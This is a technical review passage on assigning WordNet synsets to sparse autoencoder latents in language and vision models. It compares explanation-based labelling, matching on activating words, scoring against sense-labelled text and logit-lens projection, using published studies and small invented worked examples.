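Zhang and colleagues found the same leniency towards broad descriptions in their study of latents for initial letters. For each letter, they took the smallest latent that fired on at least 70 percent of the tokens beginning with it. The latent for *b* also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", where the letter comes later. A written rule for *b* scored 0.93 on a held-out sample but had an F1 of only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. (F1 combines the share of accepted tokens that are correct with the share of correct tokens that the rule accepts.) The held-out samples contained fixed numbers of tokens from each group, so they had far fewer wrong tokens for a broad rule to accept than the vocabulary does. This is a reason to test synset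 labels on text in its natural proportions, or at least to weight the results to match them.

General latents may be the hardest to label. None of the eight latents with another latent below them passed, although eight is too few for a firm conclusion. These eight fired on far more tokens than the others, which seems to explain much of the difference. Among latents that fired on similar numbers of tokens, the pass rate was 22 percent both for those above another latent and for those below one.

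A further test used pairs of latents in which the broad latent fires on most of the narrow latent's tokens. In 40 pairs whose broad latent fired on less than 1 percent of all tokens, the broad latent's rule matched 81 percent of the narrow latent's tokens but only 35 percent of the broad latent's remaining tokens. Zhang and colleagues still judged that 70 percent of these pairs linked a general concept to a more specific one. A label can therefore support a correct link even if it describes only part of what the broad latent represents. In a WordNet mapping, using such a label could give the broad latent a synset that is too specific, perhaps the same one as the narrow latent's.

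An explanation can also accurately describe the passages that activate a latent and still mislead, if the latent doesn't activate on similar passages. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tested whether latents activate on similar texts, without using explanations. For each latent, a language model saw 15 activating examples and wrote 10 similar texts. The latent's *sensitivity* is the share of these texts that activated it.

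Their main sample came from a dictionary of one million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6 percent) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less. Poor imitations do not explain the failures, because human judges found 79 percent of the texts that failed to activate a latent indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 percent of the texts that did activate it.

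The true rate of this problem may be higher than 6 percent. Tian and colleagues kept only 2,061 of the 10,000 latents they drew. They dropped those with too few examples and those that stopped firing on shortened versions of their own examples. This filtering probably favoured simple latents. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew. A latent with low sensitivity that is labelled "dogs" may fire on only some passages about dogs. The synset dog may still be the best choice, but the label doesn't show that the latent misses the other passages, and a co-activation test may miss links that depend on them.

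The same study provides evidence that automatic labels tend to be too broad. In early trials, adding a latent's written description to the prompt made the generated texts less likely to activate the latent. After looking at samples, Tian and colleagues suspected that some descriptions were too general and imprecise.

Other latents have no pattern to describe. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines explanations that three language models wrote for each of 16,384 latents from Gemma 2 9B, all scored by detection, fuzzing and embedding. Three interpretability researchers each made 138 to 168 diagnoses of these explanations by hand, and a classifier extended their judgments to the rest of the dictionary. By this count, 45 to 51 percent of latents had a good explanation, and another 43 to 46 percent fired on examples without any coherent pattern.

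Those shares are rough because the classifier was unreliable. On a reference set of 233 latents, its labels averaged an F1 of 0.23 to 0.29 across the diagnostic categories, compared with 0.60 to 0.65 for the labels assigned by hand. The reference set reflects the judgment of one of the paper's authors, who had help from a language model.

A rule based only on score thresholds classed 58 percent of the incoherent latents as well explained, whereas the three researchers' sessions correctly identified 67 to 87 percent of them. The rule accepted any average score above 0.35, although guessing scores 0.5, so a stricter threshold would probably have done better. In a WordNet mapping, each incoherent latent that passes the filter is likely to receive a synset it should not have.

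Some mistakes are visible only when someone compares two latents. One researcher found a latent that fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own latent. The second latent's explanation, "references to 'state'", was accurate, but the two latents seem to split a spelling pattern arbitrarily. A linker given only this explanation would probably assign the second latent one of WordNet's synsets for "state".

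### Do newer explainers help?

*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains latents without using passages that activate them. It adds a latent's decoder direction to the internal activations of a language model trained to describe such directions in words. Once trained, the model can explain the latents of a new dictionary without first running a large corpus through that dictionary.

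The best version, based on Gemma 3 27B, agreed with Neuronpedia's explanation for 52 percent of a general test sample and 56 percent of a sample with stricter quality requirements. At a late layer of the same model, agreement fell to about a quarter. Meng and colleagues caution that agreement does not establish correctness, because the reference explanations are also inferred from activating examples.

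The more serious limitation for this mapping is that the model was trained on those same explanations, which Neuronpedia derived from each latent's strongest activations. If an explanation is too narrow or too broad, the model will probably reproduce the error. Two explanations with essentially the same meaning can also lead to different synsets, as "poodles and similar dogs" and "dog breeds" might.

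*SAGE* (Han, Xu et al., 2025) addresses the level of generality more directly. GPT-5 proposes several explanations of a latent and writes sentences that should activate the latent if an explanation is right. After seeing the actual activations, it accepts, rejects or refines each explanation and tries again.

Neuronpedia's method labeled one latent "English negative contractions using 'n't'". The latent did not fire on "won't" or "don't", so SAGE narrowed the label to "can't". SAGE also confirmed that another latent responded to locks in computer code, not to locks on doors. This distinction is useful for WordNet, which places the two meanings in different parts of its hierarchy. Both methods used GPT-5, so the improvement came from the testing, not from a better language model.

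Han and colleagues measured two kinds of accuracy on 10 latents from each of four layers in three models. Generative accuracy is the share of sentences written from the explanation that activate the latent to at least half of its highest known strength. It rose at every layer, for instance from 0.30 to 0.80 at layer 7 of Gemma 2 2B. Predictive accuracy is the correlation between predicted and actual activations on held-out text. It improved much less, from 0.65 to 0.70 at the same layer, and not at all at one layer of Qwen3-4B.

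The gap matters because generative accuracy gives broad labels lower scores but can give narrow ones higher scores. If L4 fires strongly on "poodle" and weakly on "beagle", every sentence written from the label "poodles" will succeed, while some written from "dog breeds" will fall below the threshold, so the wrong label will score higher. Predictive accuracy can reveal this error because the held-out text includes weaker activations, but SAGE gained least on that measure. With only ten latents per layer, the size of either effect is uncertain.

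WordNet could supply the missing tests. If the candidate synset for L4 is poodle, the language model would also write sentences about beagles, terriers, wolves and cats. If L4 activated on "beagle", that would show that poodle is too narrow. If it didn't activate on "wolf", that would count against canine, unless a more specific latent had activated in its place.

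## Assigning synsets from activating words and sense-labelled examples

Many of the words that activate latents are in WordNet, so a researcher can look them up without using written explanations of the latents. If the text is already labelled with synsets, the researcher can also measure how closely a latent's activations follow each synset.

### From tokens to words

Token matching begins with a list of the tokens on which a latent fires, often the 20 or 50 with the strongest activations. Many tokens are pieces of words. Suppose a tokenizer splits "poodle" into "p" and "oodle" and L4 fires only on the second piece. WordNet has no entry for "oodle", so the program has to recover the whole word from the text. It should also check whether the latent fires on the same piece in other words. A latent that also fires on "oodle" in "noodle" is responding to spelling, so no synset fits it.

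A lemmatiser then reduces each word to its dictionary form, so that "wolves" becomes "wolf". It requires the part of speech, since "bear" is a noun in "the bear slept" but a verb in "bear the cost". Looking up each noun in WordNet gives a list of candidate synsets.

This procedure fails for latents that fire near the relevant word rather than on it. A language model's activations at one token depend on the text before it, so a latent for dogs could fire on "barked", or on the full stop after a sentence about a poodle. A language model that writes explanations can detect this pattern because it receives whole snippets, but a list of activating words leaves out the surrounding text.

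### Choosing a sense for each word

L4 is easy to assign, because "poodle", "beagle" and "terrier" have one noun sense each. For words with several senses, the simplest rule is to take the first one listed. WordNet generally orders senses by how often they occur in a set of hand-labelled texts, so the rule works well for many common words. Senses that never occur in those texts follow in arbitrary order, which is probably why WordNet's entry for "crane" lists the writer Stephen Crane before the machine and the bird. This rule therefore assigns L5 to the writer, and its link from L6, the bird latent, fails.

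WordNet marks entries for named individuals as instances, so a program can drop them when "crane" appears in lower case. That removes both writers and the constellation. The first remaining sense is the machine, so the link from L6 still fails, as it would even for a latent that fired only on the bird.

The words in a list can also help disambiguate one another, but they don't always settle the sense. In L1, a "wolf" can also be a man who pursues women, a "fox" a sly deceiver, a "bear" an investor who expects prices to fall, and a "lion" a celebrity, so all four words fit under both carnivore and person. Carnivore is the better choice because it has a few hundred synsets below it, while person has thousands, so four unrelated words are much more likely to share person by chance.

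A word-sense disambiguation program uses the surrounding text to choose a sense for each occurrence of a word. The best English result in *Combating the Curse of Multilinguality in Cross-Lingual WSD* (Berend, 2022) is an F-score of 77.9, so roughly one label in five is wrong. Scattered errors matter little for a latent with many activating passages. Suppose a program labels "crane" in 20 passages on which L5 fires, 12 times as the bird and 8 times as the machine. If the true sense were always the bird and errors were independent, 8 or more errors would occur only about 5 percent of the time (calculated here). L5 more likely responds to both senses, but errors on the same word are rarely independent, because a program that mislabels "crane" once tends to do so again in similar sentences.

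### Combining the words into one synset

Once each word has a synset, the simplest way to combine the synsets is a vote. This works for L2, whose words "dog" and "dogs" share a lemma, but L4's three words produce a three-way tie. If each word votes for its direct hypernym instead, L1 is assigned to canine with two votes, from "wolf" and "fox", even though bears and lions are not canines.

The lowest common hypernym avoids this because it has to cover every word. As in the original example, it gives *carnivore* for L1 and *dog* for L4, but only *whole* for L5. The rule is also very sensitive to stray words, which the next table illustrates by adding a single word to L1's list of wolf, fox, bear and lion.

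| Word added to L1 | Lowest common hypernym | Steps above carnivore |
|---|---|---|
| None | carnivore | 0 |
| eagle | vertebrate | 3 |
| beetle | animal | 5 |
| tree | organism | 6 |
| cage | whole | 8 |
| winter | entity | 11 |

A word like "cage" could easily enter the list from a passage about a zoo. If each of 20 words has a 5 percent chance of being a stray, 64 percent of lists will contain at least one. The resulting error is easy to miss in the final score because *whole* is also an ancestor of *dog* and *cat*, so the links from L1 would still agree with WordNet.

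One remedy is to choose the lowest synset that covers most of the words instead of all of them. If the synset must cover at least 80 percent, L1 stays at carnivore when "cage" is added, because carnivore covers four of the five words. The threshold should not be much lower, because at 60 percent L4 would move from dog to hunting dog, which covers "beagle" and "terrier" but not "poodle".

An enrichment test removes the need for a fixed percentage. It compares how often a latent's words fall under a synset with how often words in general do. Biologists use the same idea to find out which functions are unusually common in a list of genes. Let $n_\ell$ be the number of nouns on which latent $\ell$ fires, $n_{\ell s}$ the number of those that fall at or below synset $s$, and $q$ the share of all nouns in the text that fall there. If the latent fired on nouns at random, the probability of at least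 $n_{\ell s}$ matches would be

$$P = \sum_{k=n_{\ell s}}^{n_\ell} \binom{n_\ell}{k}\, q^k (1-q)^{n_\ell-k}$$

Each latent is assigned the synset with the smallest probability. Suppose L4 fires on 40 nouns in a sample of 100,000: all 20 occurrences of "poodle", all 10 of "beagle" and all 10 of "terrier".

| Synset | Nouns at or below it | L4's activations at or below it | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
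| poodle | 20 | 20 | $10^{-63}$ |
| hunting dog | 25 | 20 | $10^{-61}$ |
| dog | 200 | 40 | $10^{-108}$ |
| animal | 2,000 | 40 | $10^{-68}$ |

Dog has by far the lowest probability because it covers all 40 activations and is still rare. If four of the 40 activations fell on unrelated words, its probability would rise only to $10^{-92}$, which would still be the lowest.

These probabilities are useful for ranking synsets, but they exaggerate the evidence because the formula treats the 40 activations as independent. A single article about poodles could supply all 20 occurrences of that word. Counting each word once per document reduces the problem. The test also depends on the chosen senses, so choosing the wrong sense of "crane" could distort the result.

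### What the strongest activations leave out

All of these rules can go wrong if the list contains only the strongest activations. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) show how misleading such a list can be in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four collections through the language model BERT and examined the ten sentences in a collection that activated a neuron most strongly. The top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs in a set of Quora questions, events on particular dates in Wikipedia passages, and people taking things out of bags and pockets in novels.

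Two annotators both found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets of top sentences, compared with 14 percent of randomly drawn sets. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections of text. Random directions in BERT's activation space produced patterns about as often as neurons did, so a coherent set of top sentences is weak evidence that a direction represents one concept. The study used ordinary neurons and one vector per sentence. Sparse autoencoder latents may well be more consistent, but anyone who assigns synsets from top activations should at least repeat the assignment on a second collection.

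Grandien and colleagues describe a soft form of absorption, in which a general latent still fires, but more weakly as the specific one fires more strongly. Suppose L1 did fire on "dog" and "lion", but only weakly, because other latents fired strongly on those words. Its strongest activations might then all be on "wolf" and "fox", and the lowest common hypernym would be canine instead of carnivore.

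Even a representative list of activating words can't show that a synset is too general, as with L2 earlier. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, imagine a "pets" neuron that fires on images of dogs and a cat but not on images of a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. Only the last three images rule out the label "animal".

### Scoring all activations against labelled text

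Text that already carries synset labels makes it possible to use the silent cases too. Let $N$ be the number of labelled nouns and $n_s$ the number labelled with synset $s$ or any synset below it. Precision is the share of a latent's activations that fall under the synset, recall is the share of the synset's occurrences on which the latent fires, and F1 combines the two:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{n_{\ell s}}{n_\ell} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{n_{\ell s}}{n_s} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

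Oikarinen and colleagues use "precision" and "recall" the other way round, because they treat the explanation as a prediction of where the neuron fires. F1 is the same under either convention. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) uses F1 on a smaller problem of this kind, sorting latents by the part of speech each matches best.

AUROC is another name for the ROC-AUC introduced earlier. It is the probability that the latent fires more strongly on a random noun under the synset, $x^+$, than on a random noun outside it, $x^-$, with ties counted as half:

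$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(f(x^+) > f(x^-)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2} P\big(f(x^+) = f(x^-)\big)$$

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often the latent and the synset occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

$$\text{PMI} = \log_2 \frac{N\, n_{\ell s}}{n_\ell\, n_s}$$

The next table gives these measures for the same invented sample of 100,000 nouns, assuming for AUROC that L4 fires equally strongly on all 40 of its words. Of the 200 nouns under dog, 150 are the word "dog" itself, on which L4 never fires. The last row excludes those 150.

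| Synset | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUROC | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| poodle | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 11.3 |
| hunting dog | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 11.0 |
| dog | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 9.0 |
| animal | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 5.6 |
| dog, leaving out "dog" itself | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 11.0 |

Precision can't distinguish dog from animal. Every other measure initially ranks poodle first, because L4 doesn't activate on the common word "dog", which sharply lowers the recall of the synset dog. Leaving that word out corrects F1, which then ranks dog well ahead of poodle, but AUROC and PMI still rank poodle first. AUROC is barely affected by the half of L4's activations that fall on other breeds, because those 20 activations are a tiny fraction of the nearly 100,000 nouns that are not poodles.

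Exempting every word on which a latent's learned children fire, such as "dog" and "cat" for L1, would make the mapping depend on the links that the comparison is supposed to test. Basing the exemptions on WordNet, for example by leaving out a candidate synset's own lemmas, avoids this circularity but would not help L1.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested measures more systematically. They randomly deleted half of the labels for a correct concept to make it too specific, and separately added wrong labels to make it too general. A sound measure should score lower in both cases. Of 18 measures, only F1, intersection over union, the area under the precision-recall curve, Pearson correlation and cosine similarity passed. AUROC failed, as did scores computed only on the strongest activations or on a mixture of strong and random ones. Passing is a minimum requirement, as the unadjusted F1 for L4 shows.

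PMI is also known to overrate rare synsets. If a synset's only occurrence in the sample happens to be among L4's 40 activations, its PMI is 11.3, the same as for poodle with 20 matches. Normalising PMI by dividing it by $-\log_2(n_{\ell s}/N)$ separates the two, giving 0.92 for poodle and 0.68 for the synset with one match. Requiring a minimum number of matches serves the same purpose and is easier to explain.

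F1 is therefore the most sensible default among these measures, but it requires choosing how strong an activation must be to count. The area under the precision-recall curve avoids this choice by averaging over all cutoffs.

### Labels from ImageNet

The largest experiments with WordNet labels use images. ImageNet's classes are synsets, so its photographs are already labelled by sense. For example, it has two classes called "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine.

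*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) used 50,000 ImageNet photographs from 1,000 classes and added labels for 473 of the classes' hypernyms. Its method, INVERT, gives each neuron the label with the highest AUROC, or a combination of labels such as "recreational vehicle or trailer truck or garbage truck".

INVERT's labels were tested on the output neurons of three image classifiers, where the correct label is known because each neuron corresponds to one class. INVERT found the right class for 73 to 87 percent of these neurons, while Network Dissection, an older method based on overlap between activations and image regions, found it for about 19 percent. Every correct answer was one of 1,000 specific classes, so the test doesn't show whether INVERT can recognise a neuron that represents a general synset such as carnivore.

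That is doubtful, because Bykov and colleagues report that the highest AUROC usually belongs to a single narrow class, just as poodle scores higher than dog for L4. They therefore require a label to cover a minimum share of the images. For one neuron, the three-vehicle label above covered 0.3 percent of images and had an AUROC of 0.96. When they required at least 1 percent, the label became a broader combination of public transport and motor vehicles, and its AUROC fell to 0.82. The minimum share largely determines how general the label is, which matters as much in a test of hierarchy as the choice between dog and canine.

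INVERT also includes a significance test, which guards against labels that fit only by chance but can't identify the best label. In the invented sample, even the label "animal", with an AUROC of 0.51 for L4, would pass easily because all 40 activations are on animals.

INVERT's handling of ties has to change for sparse latents. Its formula counts a pair only if the activation on the matching image is strictly higher, so ties count as zero. Ties are rare for the ordinary neurons that Bykov and colleagues studied, but a sparse latent is zero on most inputs, so it produces many ties. Under INVERT's formula, dog would score 0.20 for L4, apparently far worse than guessing, instead of 0.60.

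A labelling method can assign the wrong label when the right one is missing. INVERT initially labelled one neuron "African chameleon". After Bykov and colleagues added images with watermarks in Chinese and Latin script, the label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUROC of 0.99. WordNet also lacks entries for most visual or stylistic patterns.

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, come closest to applying WordNet to real sparse autoencoder latents. They trained an autoencoder with 12,288 latents on each of the 40 layers of DINOv2, an image model. For each latent $k$, they collected the set $C_k$ of ImageNet classes on which it fires and took the lowest common hypernym $h_k$ of that set. Because a class can have several common hypernyms, they defined the lowest as the one with the fewest ImageNet classes below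 it. They then calculated how much of that synset the latent covers:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|C_k|}{|L(h_k)|}$$

Here $L(h_k)$ is the set of ImageNet classes under $h_k$. They also measured the average number of steps from the classes in $C_k$ up to $h_k$, which shows how general the assigned synset is.

Low coverage is a useful warning that the lowest common hypernym is too broad. At layer 24, for instance, one latent fired on seven species of bird and had a coverage of 0.119, which implies that ImageNet has 59 classes under the assigned synset. Most latents at that layer fired either on a single class or on many unrelated ones. At layer 36, 90 latents fired on several classes and had a coverage of 1.0, including latents for warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays. (The discussion in the paper states that early layers align better with the hierarchy, but the results show the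 opposite.)

Those 90 are less than 1 percent of the dictionary. Olson and colleagues warn that the lowest common hypernym may unduly penalise a latent that is coherent except for one class, so there may be other good matches among the latents with low coverage. They do not say how many images of a class a latent must fire on for the class to count, and a lenient rule would add stray classes. High coverage can also mislead, because it depends on which classes ImageNet contains. The only whales in ImageNet are the orca and the grey whale, so a latent that fires on those two covers the synset whale completely, whether or not it fires on sperm whales or belugas.

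This procedure assigns synsets to individual latents but does not test links between them.

### Berend's matrix of senses and coordinates

Berend has built an association matrix for text on a large scale, although his purpose was to disambiguate words and not to label latents. He introduced the method in 2020 and extended it to other languages in 2022. It starts with the vectors $y_i$ that a language model produces for words in context and finds a dictionary $D$ and sparse, non-negative codes $\alpha_i$ that reconstruct them:

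$$\min_{D,\,\alpha_i \ge 0} \sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert y_i - D\alpha_i \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \alpha_i \rVert_1$$

Each code has 3,000 coordinates, which play the same role as latents. A sparse autoencoder computes its activations with a trained encoder, whereas Berend finds each word's code by solving a small optimisation problem.

He then goes through text labelled with word senses and adds up how strongly each coordinate is active on words with each sense. Converting the totals to PMI gives a matrix $\Phi$ with one row per sense and one column per coordinate. To label a new word with code $\alpha$, the program multiplies the two and picks the sense with the highest score:

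$$\hat{s} = \arg\max_s \sum_j \Phi_{sj}\, \alpha_j$$

On English text, this worked better than comparing a word's original vector with the average vector for each sense. At the best layer of BERT, the F-score was 77.9 with sparse codes and 74.5 with the original vectors, and the sparse codes also scored higher at the other three layers Berend tested. He used a linear map from other languages into the English model's space to reuse the matrix without labelled text in those languages. Across 17 languages, the average F-score rose from 62.0 to 68.5, though part of this gain came from replacing a multilingual model with a separate model for each language.

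These results show that sparse coordinates carry information about WordNet senses, but they are only indirect evidence for mapping individual latents. Berend's program combines all the coordinates that are active on a word, so it can choose the right sense even if no single coordinate corresponds to one sense. Mapping latents requires reading the matrix in the other direction, from each coordinate to its best synset, and the F-scores do not measure how often that synset would be right. The matrix is easy to build for any dictionary once labelled text is available, but turning it into final assignments is a separate problem.

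### Do latents separate the senses of a word?

Choosing between the two senses of "crane" makes sense only if latents tend to respond to one meaning. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, using 1,112 pairs of short texts that share a target word. In half of the pairs, the word has the same meaning in both texts, as when "space" refers to a gap between teeth in one and a clearing in the jungle in the other. In the other half, the meanings differ, as when "space" means outer space in only one of the texts. For each text, they found the latent that fired most strongly on the target word. With an ideal dictionary, the two texts in a pair would have the same top latent exactly when the word has the same meaning in both.

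In this test, recall is the share of same-meaning pairs with the same top latent, and precision is the share of pairs with the same top latent that really do have the same meaning. Specificity is the share of different-meaning pairs with different top latents:

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\text{different meaning, different latent}}{\text{all pairs with different meanings}}$$

All three measures are necessary. If a dictionary's top latent depended only on the word, its F1 would be 0.67 and its specificity zero (calculated here). If its top latents were random, its specificity would be near 1, as Minegishi and colleagues confirmed, but it would not detect any shared meaning.

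Most of the experiments used autoencoders trained on layer 4 of GPT-2 small. Larger dictionaries separated meanings more accurately, but the gain levelled off when the dictionary was about 64 times the size of the model's own vectors. Among the activation functions, ReLU, the oldest and simplest, gave the highest F1, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK, even though researchers developed the newer functions to improve reconstruction and sparsity. Better reconstruction therefore does not guarantee that latents will be easier to match to synsets.

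Specificity increased from about the sixth of the model's twelve layers onward. It was also higher for autoencoders trained on the output of the attention component, which moves information between words, though their F1 was lower. A latent from an early layer is therefore more likely to resemble L5, which responds to both senses of "crane". A middle or late layer is probably a better starting point for comparing a hierarchy with WordNet.

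The evidence has limits. By default, Minegishi and colleagues trained their autoencoders on texts from the same source as the test, whereas most dictionaries are trained on general web text. They also considered only the strongest latent, which they caution may reflect something other than the word's meaning. If it tracked the word's position, for instance, a weaker latent could still separate the two senses perfectly. Scoring every latent against labelled text would find that weaker latent.

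### How much sense-labelled text there is

The main source of sense-labelled text is SemCor, which George Miller's group at Princeton published in the early 1990s. It contains roughly 226,000 words labelled with WordNet senses, in 352 texts from a collection of American English printed in 1961. The labels originally referred to an older version of WordNet, and a program later converted them to version 3.0.

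SemCor is large enough for general synsets but far too small for most specific ones. General synsets have more examples because a word labelled as "dog" also counts as an example of "carnivore" and "animal". SemCor's labels cover about 33,000 of the roughly 207,000 word senses in WordNet, or 16 percent. Those senses have fewer than seven examples on average, and a few common senses account for a large share of the examples. To have 20 examples, a synset needs to make up about one in 11,000 labelled words. A word that occurs once per million words would probably not appear in SemCor.

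Berend adds WordNet's own definitions and example sentences to SemCor, which brings in many senses that SemCor lacks. But one or two examples of a sense are too few to estimate recall, and dictionary definitions differ from the text on which latents normally fire. Automatic labelling can produce as much labelled text as needed, but it introduces the errors described above, which tend to affect rare senses because the labelling programs learn mostly from SemCor.

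Human labels are also uncertain. When people choose among WordNet senses independently, they typically agree on about 70 to 80 percent of words, and many disagreements are between close senses, such as the two senses of "school" discussed earlier. If 20 percent of the labels are wrong, a latent that follows one synset perfectly will have a measured precision of about 0.8. Label errors bias assignments towards general synsets, whose measured precision falls less because a beagle mislabelled as a terrier still counts correctly towards dog.

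Token matching can fill part of this gap. Specific words such as "poodle" and "beagle" usually have only one noun sense, so they need no sense-labelled examples. A reasonable approach is to use the enrichment test on ordinary text for latents that fire on rare, unambiguous words, and to save SemCor for latents that fire on common words with several senses.

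## Assigning synsets by projecting latents onto synset word lists

Written explanations and lists of activating words both require running a large amount of text through the model, but a third method needs only the weights of the model and the autoencoder. When a latent fires, it adds its decoder direction to the model's activations, which makes some words more likely to come next and others less likely. If the words the latent promotes are mostly kinds of dog, dog is a natural synset for it.

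### Averaging logits over a word list

For every token $y$ that it can produce, a language model has a vector $\gamma(y)$, the token's *unembedding*. The dot product of this vector with the activations at the last layer is the token's *logit*, a score that the model turns into a probability. Putting latent $i$'s decoder direction in place of the activations gives an estimate of the latent's direct effect on each token:

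$$\ell_i(y) = \gamma(y)^\top d_i$$

Researchers call this the *logit lens*. To score a synset $s$, one collects its words and those of all its descendants in a list $Y_s$. The list for carnivore then includes "wolf", "cat" and "poodle". The score is the average logit on this list minus the average on a background list $B$ of other words, divided by the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of the latent's logits over the whole vocabulary:

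$$A_{is} = \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\left(\frac{1}{|Y_s|}\sum_{y \in Y_s} \ell_i(y) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{y \in B} \ell_i(y)\right)$$

The choice of background can change the result. Bloom and Lin (2024), in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, found latents in GPT-2 small that promote about half the vocabulary and suppress the rest, depending on whether a token starts with a space or a capital letter. If the word lists consist of tokens that start with a space, a latent that promotes such tokens would score well on every synset against a background of all tokens. Other WordNet nouns with the same spacing and capitalization make a better background.

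A few extreme logits can also dominate an average. Bloom and Lin instead use a rank-based test related to the enrichment test described earlier. It ranks the tokens from most promoted to most suppressed and keeps a running total, which rises at each token in the set and falls at every other token. The total reaches a high peak if the set is concentrated near the top of the ranking. They applied the test to sets such as verb forms and first names, but it would also work on synset word lists.

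The length of the list also matters, because random variation averages out over more words. If the logits were independent, the standard error of the average over $n$ words would be about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The next table uses invented lists and logits for L4, the latent for "poodle", "beagle" and "terrier".

| Synset | Words on its list | Average score | Standard errors above background | Average for words not on the list in the row above |
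|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 60 | 2.00 | 15.5 | 2.00 |
| carnivore | 150 | 1.28 | 15.7 | 0.80 |
| animal | 600 | 0.55 | 13.3 | 0.30 |

Dog has the highest average score, but carnivore comes out slightly ahead after correcting for list length. Most of carnivore's score comes from the dog words on its list. Even if L4 promoted no animal words other than the dog words, animal would still score 4.9 standard errors above the background. A safer rule is to move up to a hypernym only if the words it adds also score well.

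### Choosing a space for the comparison

The second version of the method estimates one vector for each synset and takes its cosine with the latent's decoder direction. This requires deciding how to measure angles, because the model's behaviour does not determine the cosine between two unembeddings. The model's output depends only on dot products between activations and unembeddings. Stretching all the unembeddings along some direction and shrinking the activations to match would change the cosine but none of the output probabilities.

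Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, settle the matter by requiring that concepts which can vary freely, such as the language of a text and the sex of the person it describes, be at right angles. They approximate this by *whitening* the unembeddings, which gives them equal variance in every direction:

$$g(y) = C^{-1/2}\big(\gamma(y) - \bar\gamma\big)$$

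Here $\bar\gamma$ is the mean of all the unembeddings and $C$ is their covariance matrix. A decoder direction belongs with the activations, so it needs the opposite transformation, $C^{1/2} d_i$. With a synset vector $v_s$ in the whitened space, the score is

$$\cos(i,s) = \frac{(C^{1/2} d_i)^\top v_s}{\lVert C^{1/2} d_i \rVert\, \lVert v_s \rVert}$$

This version is similar to the first if $v_s$ is the mean of the whitened vectors on the list. The cosine then equals $A_{is}$, computed with the whole vocabulary as background, divided by the length of $v_s$ (derived here, not in the paper). The two versions can therefore differ substantially only if $v_s$ comes from something better than a mean.

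### How Park and colleagues estimate synset vectors

Park and colleagues estimated vectors for 957 WordNet synsets in Gemma 2B, defining each synset by a list of words. They repeated the work on LLaMA-3-8B with largely similar results. They did not study sparse autoencoder latents, so their results concern only the synset side of the comparison.

Each synset's word list contained the words of all its descendants, along with their plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. The lists included only single tokens that begin with a space. Synsets with fewer than 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary were dropped, which left 593 noun and 364 verb synsets. A synset with only one child was merged with that child. If a synset had several hypernyms, only one was used when comparing child with parent.

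The 593 noun synsets are 0.7 percent of WordNet's total, and few of them are specific. The part of the hierarchy that Park and colleagues show for animal has 15 synsets, including carnivore, bird and domestic animal, but none for dogs, cats or wading birds. With these lists, L1 to L4 could at best map to carnivore or domestic animal, neither of which is an ancestor of the other, and L6 would share the synset bird with the bird sense of L5. None of the four links in the six-latent example could then agree with WordNet. Lowering the minimum would restore specific synsets but leave fewer words for estimating their vectors.

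A good synset vector should give every word on the list about the same projection and separate those words from the rest of the vocabulary. Park and colleagues used a form of linear discriminant analysis, which starts from the mean $m_s$ of the whitened word vectors and gives less weight to directions in which the words differ from one another:

$$u_s = \frac{C_s^{+}\, m_s}{\lVert C_s^{+}\, m_s \rVert} \qquad v_s = (u_s^\top m_s)\, u_s$$

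The matrix $C_s^{+}$ is a pseudo-inverse of the covariance matrix of the words on the list. Gemma's vectors have 2,048 dimensions and most lists have far fewer words, so the covariance matrix was estimated with a standard method for small samples. Projections onto the plain mean varied more from word to word.

Park and colleagues checked the vectors by estimating each one from 70 percent of its synset's word list and projecting the remaining words onto it. The projections were scaled so that the expected value is 1 for a member of the synset and 0 for a non-member. For most synsets, the held-out words averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the unembeddings were shuffled, so that each word had some other word's vector, the held-out words also fell to about 0. The vectors therefore depend on something that the words in a synset share.

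They also tested whether each vector affects only its own concept. Adding the direction from plant to animal raised the logits of animal words relative to plant words by 5.1 on average. The logit difference between reptile and mammal words changed by only 0.06 on average, but the standard deviation was 1.2, so many individual pairs changed more.

### Orthogonality and arbitrary word lists

Park and colleagues' main claim is that the vector for a child concept, such as bird, should be the vector for its parent, animal, plus a second part at right angles to it. They prove this from the requirement that making the model more likely to mention an animal should not change the relative probability of it mentioning mammals and birds. In Gemma, the cosine between a parent's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors was close to zero, as expected.

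The forum post *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* objected to a version of Park and colleagues' paper that had won a prize at a 2024 workshop. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues develop the objection in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. They ran Park and colleagues' code on five nonsense categories of about 100 unrelated words each, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and found similar right angles. Words for joy had values centred near zero along the direction for sadness, although one would expect opposites to have negative values. Random, untrained unembeddings also gave the same geometry.

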